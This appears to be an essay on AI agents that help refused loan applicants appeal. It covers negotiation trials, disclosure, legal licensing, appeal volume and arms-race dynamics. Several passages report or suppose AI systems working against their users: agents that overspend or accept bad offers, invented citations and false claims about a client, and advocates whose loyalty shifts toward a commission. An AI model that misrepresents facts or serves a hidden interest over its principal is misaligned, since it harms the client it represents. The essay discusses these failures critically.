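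The median item cost $12, so these gaps are not trivial. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. After the trading, participants ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced which. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six. The survey shows that the difference was not obvious, but it included too few people to show that nobody noticed.

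Anthropic calls this a pilot with volunteers. They were colleagues trading ping-pong balls and snowboards, with no reason to cheat each other. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that the choice of model matters. When AI agents negotiated purchases for consumers and merchants, different models got significantly different deals for the people they represented. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable offers.

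Having the better agent should matter less in an appeal than in a market. An old bicycle has no correct price, so the client keeps whatever the stronger agent wins by haggling. An appeal has a right answer under the bank's own rule, a third person may decide it, and documents can settle it. If the applicant has a receipt for the repaid debt, it is still proof of payment however clever the bank's agent is.

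An advocate's skill matters more when the answer depends on judgment, such as whether a new employment contract outweighs a low score. It also matters more when the bank offers a compromise, perhaps a smaller loan at a higher rate, because the appeal then becomes a negotiation. Failing to notice that an advocate performed poorly is more worrying in an appeal than in a market. A seller can look up what similar bicycles cost, but a refused applicant whose advocate argued badly learns only that she lost.

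### Skill without the bank's records

An AI advocate can help an applicant argue skillfully, but its only information about the bank's decision is what the bank has disclosed. Its usefulness therefore depends on what the applicant can show it.

Suppose the bank's letter gives only one reason, that her debts are too high for her income. The advocate can work out from her own statements that she earns $2,500 a month and pays $300 of it towards debts, which is 12 per cent. It can point out that this is low, ask what figure the bank used, and cite the law that entitles her to an answer. Most people would not manage that alone. But the advocate can't tell whether the bank relied on a false entry, a strict rule or a model that penalises irregular earnings. If it must produce a confident letter with so little information, it may guess, and a wrong guess gives the bank something easy to refute.

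If the advocate has her input data, it can compare every entry with her own papers. It finds that the bank's record shows her paying $900 a month, or 36 per cent of her income, because it includes $600 for a loan she paid off two years ago. It attaches the lender's closing letter and asks the bank to run the model again. She needs little more help than this to contest a false entry, and a careful friend could have given it. AI helps more when the data fill hundreds of pages, as the log of an agentic decision might.

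If the applicant can also submit altered applications, the advocate's skill matters much more, because someone has to choose the tests. Suppose she suspects six characteristics, and the application would pass only if both her sex and her race were different. Trying all 63 combinations would exceed Stewart's limit of 50 queries. An advocate that knows something about experiments instead changes all six at once, and the application passes. It then restores the original details one at a time, and changes a detail again only if the application fails. After seven queries, only sex and race remain changed. The method can miss a problem if two changes cancel each other out in the first test, and an agentic decision would need many repeats of each query, but the method still takes far fewer queries than trying every combination.

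Human representatives often lack this sort of skill. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) point out in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that a harmed person's lawyer may be unable to audit a system or make sense of the raw results. They cite research on American public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software and still struggled to build a case, partly because they did not understand how people develop and use such software. An AI advocate might make good use of disclosures that do little for a lawyer who can't interpret them. The case for making companies disclose more is therefore stronger when AI makes this skill easy to get.

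An advocate with many clients can also gather information that no single client has. If 1,000 people refused by the same bank use one service, and 200 of them have a repaid loan still listed as outstanding, the service has found a fault in the bank's records without seeing the bank's own files. Subpostmasters had no easy way to compare experiences, so the Post Office could tell them that nobody else had trouble with Horizon. Clients would have to agree to this use of their data, and the sample would be skewed because people the bank approved have no reason to join. The service could show that many refusals share a cause, but it would struggle to show that the bank treats similar people differently.

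The advocate could also be allowed to see the secret material. Kapoor and colleagues observe that an agent could view something for its user, such as an article the user might buy, and then provably forget it. The same might be done with a confidential model. An AI advocate could examine the model on a secure machine, take questions from the applicant, and send back only an agreed type of answer, such as whether her address lowered her score. British special advocates could not take their client's questions after reading the closed evidence, largely because they might accidentally reveal some of it, and an agent that erases its memory would reduce that danger. The bank would still have to trust the machine, and enough small answers can together reveal a model. As far as the published trials show, nobody has tried this in an appeal.

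### False citations and divided loyalty

Language models sometimes invent legal authorities. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* because their brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that specialist legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also gave wrong or wrongly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of test questions.

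Newer AI systems make fewer citation errors, and software can check whether a cited case exists before anyone files the letter. Most disputes with a bank also need few citations. False statements about the client are harder to catch. If the AI makes the persuasive but false claim that she has never missed a payment, a database check won't catch it, and a reviewer who finds the missed payment may stop believing the rest of the letter. She has to read the letter before she signs it, which makes the tool somewhat less convenient.

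Loyalty is harder to ensure. An appeal assistant that belongs to the decision-maker has a conflict of interest. Caputo would require agencies to have their AI explanations checked by sampling, and would let people sue over slanted ones. Independent services have conflicts as well. A company that helps refused borrowers could earn more by passing them to another lender for a commission than by winning their appeals, and its records of their finances would be valuable to others. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company may serve users' interests at first and later stop. They propose open models that users can run themselves and credentials that certify a duty of loyalty. Even with a credential, someone still has to test the system's advice, for instance by giving it strong and weak cases and checking which clients it tells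 to give up.

### Who may give advice, and who reads the appeals

In most American states only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice. Caputo therefore suggests that an official assistant should explain the process and the requirements but not recommend whether or how to appeal, and admits that the line is blurry. Information alone can still help. In *Turner v. Rogers* the Supreme Court thought that telling Turner which question mattered, and giving him a form to answer it, could partly replace a lawyer. But most people who are refused want to know whether they should appeal, and an assistant that has read the whole file is well placed to answer that.

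Rules on who may give legal advice or represent someone vary by place and type of hearing. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice in England, and union officials, paralegals and law students have long been able to represent claimants in American unemployment appeals. Upsolve, a non-profit that wanted trained volunteers without law licences to advise New Yorkers on debt-collection lawsuits, won temporary protection from a federal court in 2022, but an appeal court set that aside in 2025 and sent the case back. Licensing does protect people from incompetent advisers, as the action against DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" shows, but it does not protect a refused borrower who would otherwise have no adviser.

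Letters that AI makes easy to write may also overwhelm the people who read them. If AI tools raised the share of denials that HealthCare.gov patients appeal from 3 in every 1,000 to 3 in every 100, insurers would have to decide about 2.6 million appeals a year. Even a modest increase can cause long delays where staff numbers are fixed. If an office can review 500 appeals a week and the number it receives rises from 400 to 600, the backlog grows by 100 a week, and after a year a new appeal waits more than ten weeks. People with good cases wait as long as everyone else, and the Harvard trial showed that even a helpful representative can delay money that a claimant was due.

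Some of the extra appeals would be sound ones that people now never make, so an organisation that complains about the volume may partly be complaining that it has to correct its mistakes. Caputo expects an assistant for public comments on new rules to help people see when they have no relevant objection, and an honest loan advocate with access to the file could do the same for applicants. Reviewers can group similar appeals, and if 200 of them trace back to the same faulty record, one correction should settle them all. Grouping is harder when AI tools word each appeal differently.

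A bank might use AI to reject appeals written by AI. The two systems would then exchange letters at almost no cost, and no person would look at the case unless the law required it.

### An arms race

The most general objection is that AI helps both sides, and the richer side more. Caputo replies that well-resourced parties have less to gain because they already dominate, while ordinary people start from almost nothing.

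A simple model shows how the two views differ. Let a be the effort behind the applicant's case and b the effort behind the bank's, and suppose her chance of winning is a / (a + b). If a is 1 and b is 19, her chance is 5 per cent. If AI adds 10 units to each side, her chance rises, as Caputo predicts, to 11 / 40, or about 28 per cent. If AI multiplies each side's effort by ten, her chance stays at 5 per cent and both sides put in more effort. If the bank then buys a better system that multiplies its original effort by thirty, while hers is still multiplied by ten, her chance falls below 2 per cent.

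There is evidence both that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker parties and that it widens it. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that GPT-4 greatly improved the exam results of the weakest law students and made the strongest do worse. In *Project Deal*, however, the person with the better model gained at the other's expense. AI could also multiply the advantage the bank gets from its records. A powerful model can do little with only a refusal letter, while the bank's model can search millions of past loans for the handful that make this refusal look normal.

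The model assumes that effort decides the case. If a document can decide it, extra effort by the bank is mostly wasted. The arms race therefore matters least in disputes about false entries and most in disputes about whether a score is a fair guide to people like the applicant. A reviewer can also make effort matter less by limiting the length of submissions, investigating the file directly, or refusing to consider any analysis that the bank has not shared with the applicant.

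Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. That may work in a market, where a buyer can go elsewhere, but a refused applicant cannot choose a different opponent. An ombudsman could give both sides the same model for the length of a case, but the bank's copy would still have access to the bank's records.

The stronger side may also respond outside the hearing. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that giving New York tenants free lawyers raised advertised rents by $22 to $38 a month within two years. New tenants pay this increase even if they never go to court. A lender that starts to lose appeals could likewise raise its rates or stop lending to people likely to appeal. It could also keep its debt records up to date, if that costs less than losing appeals.
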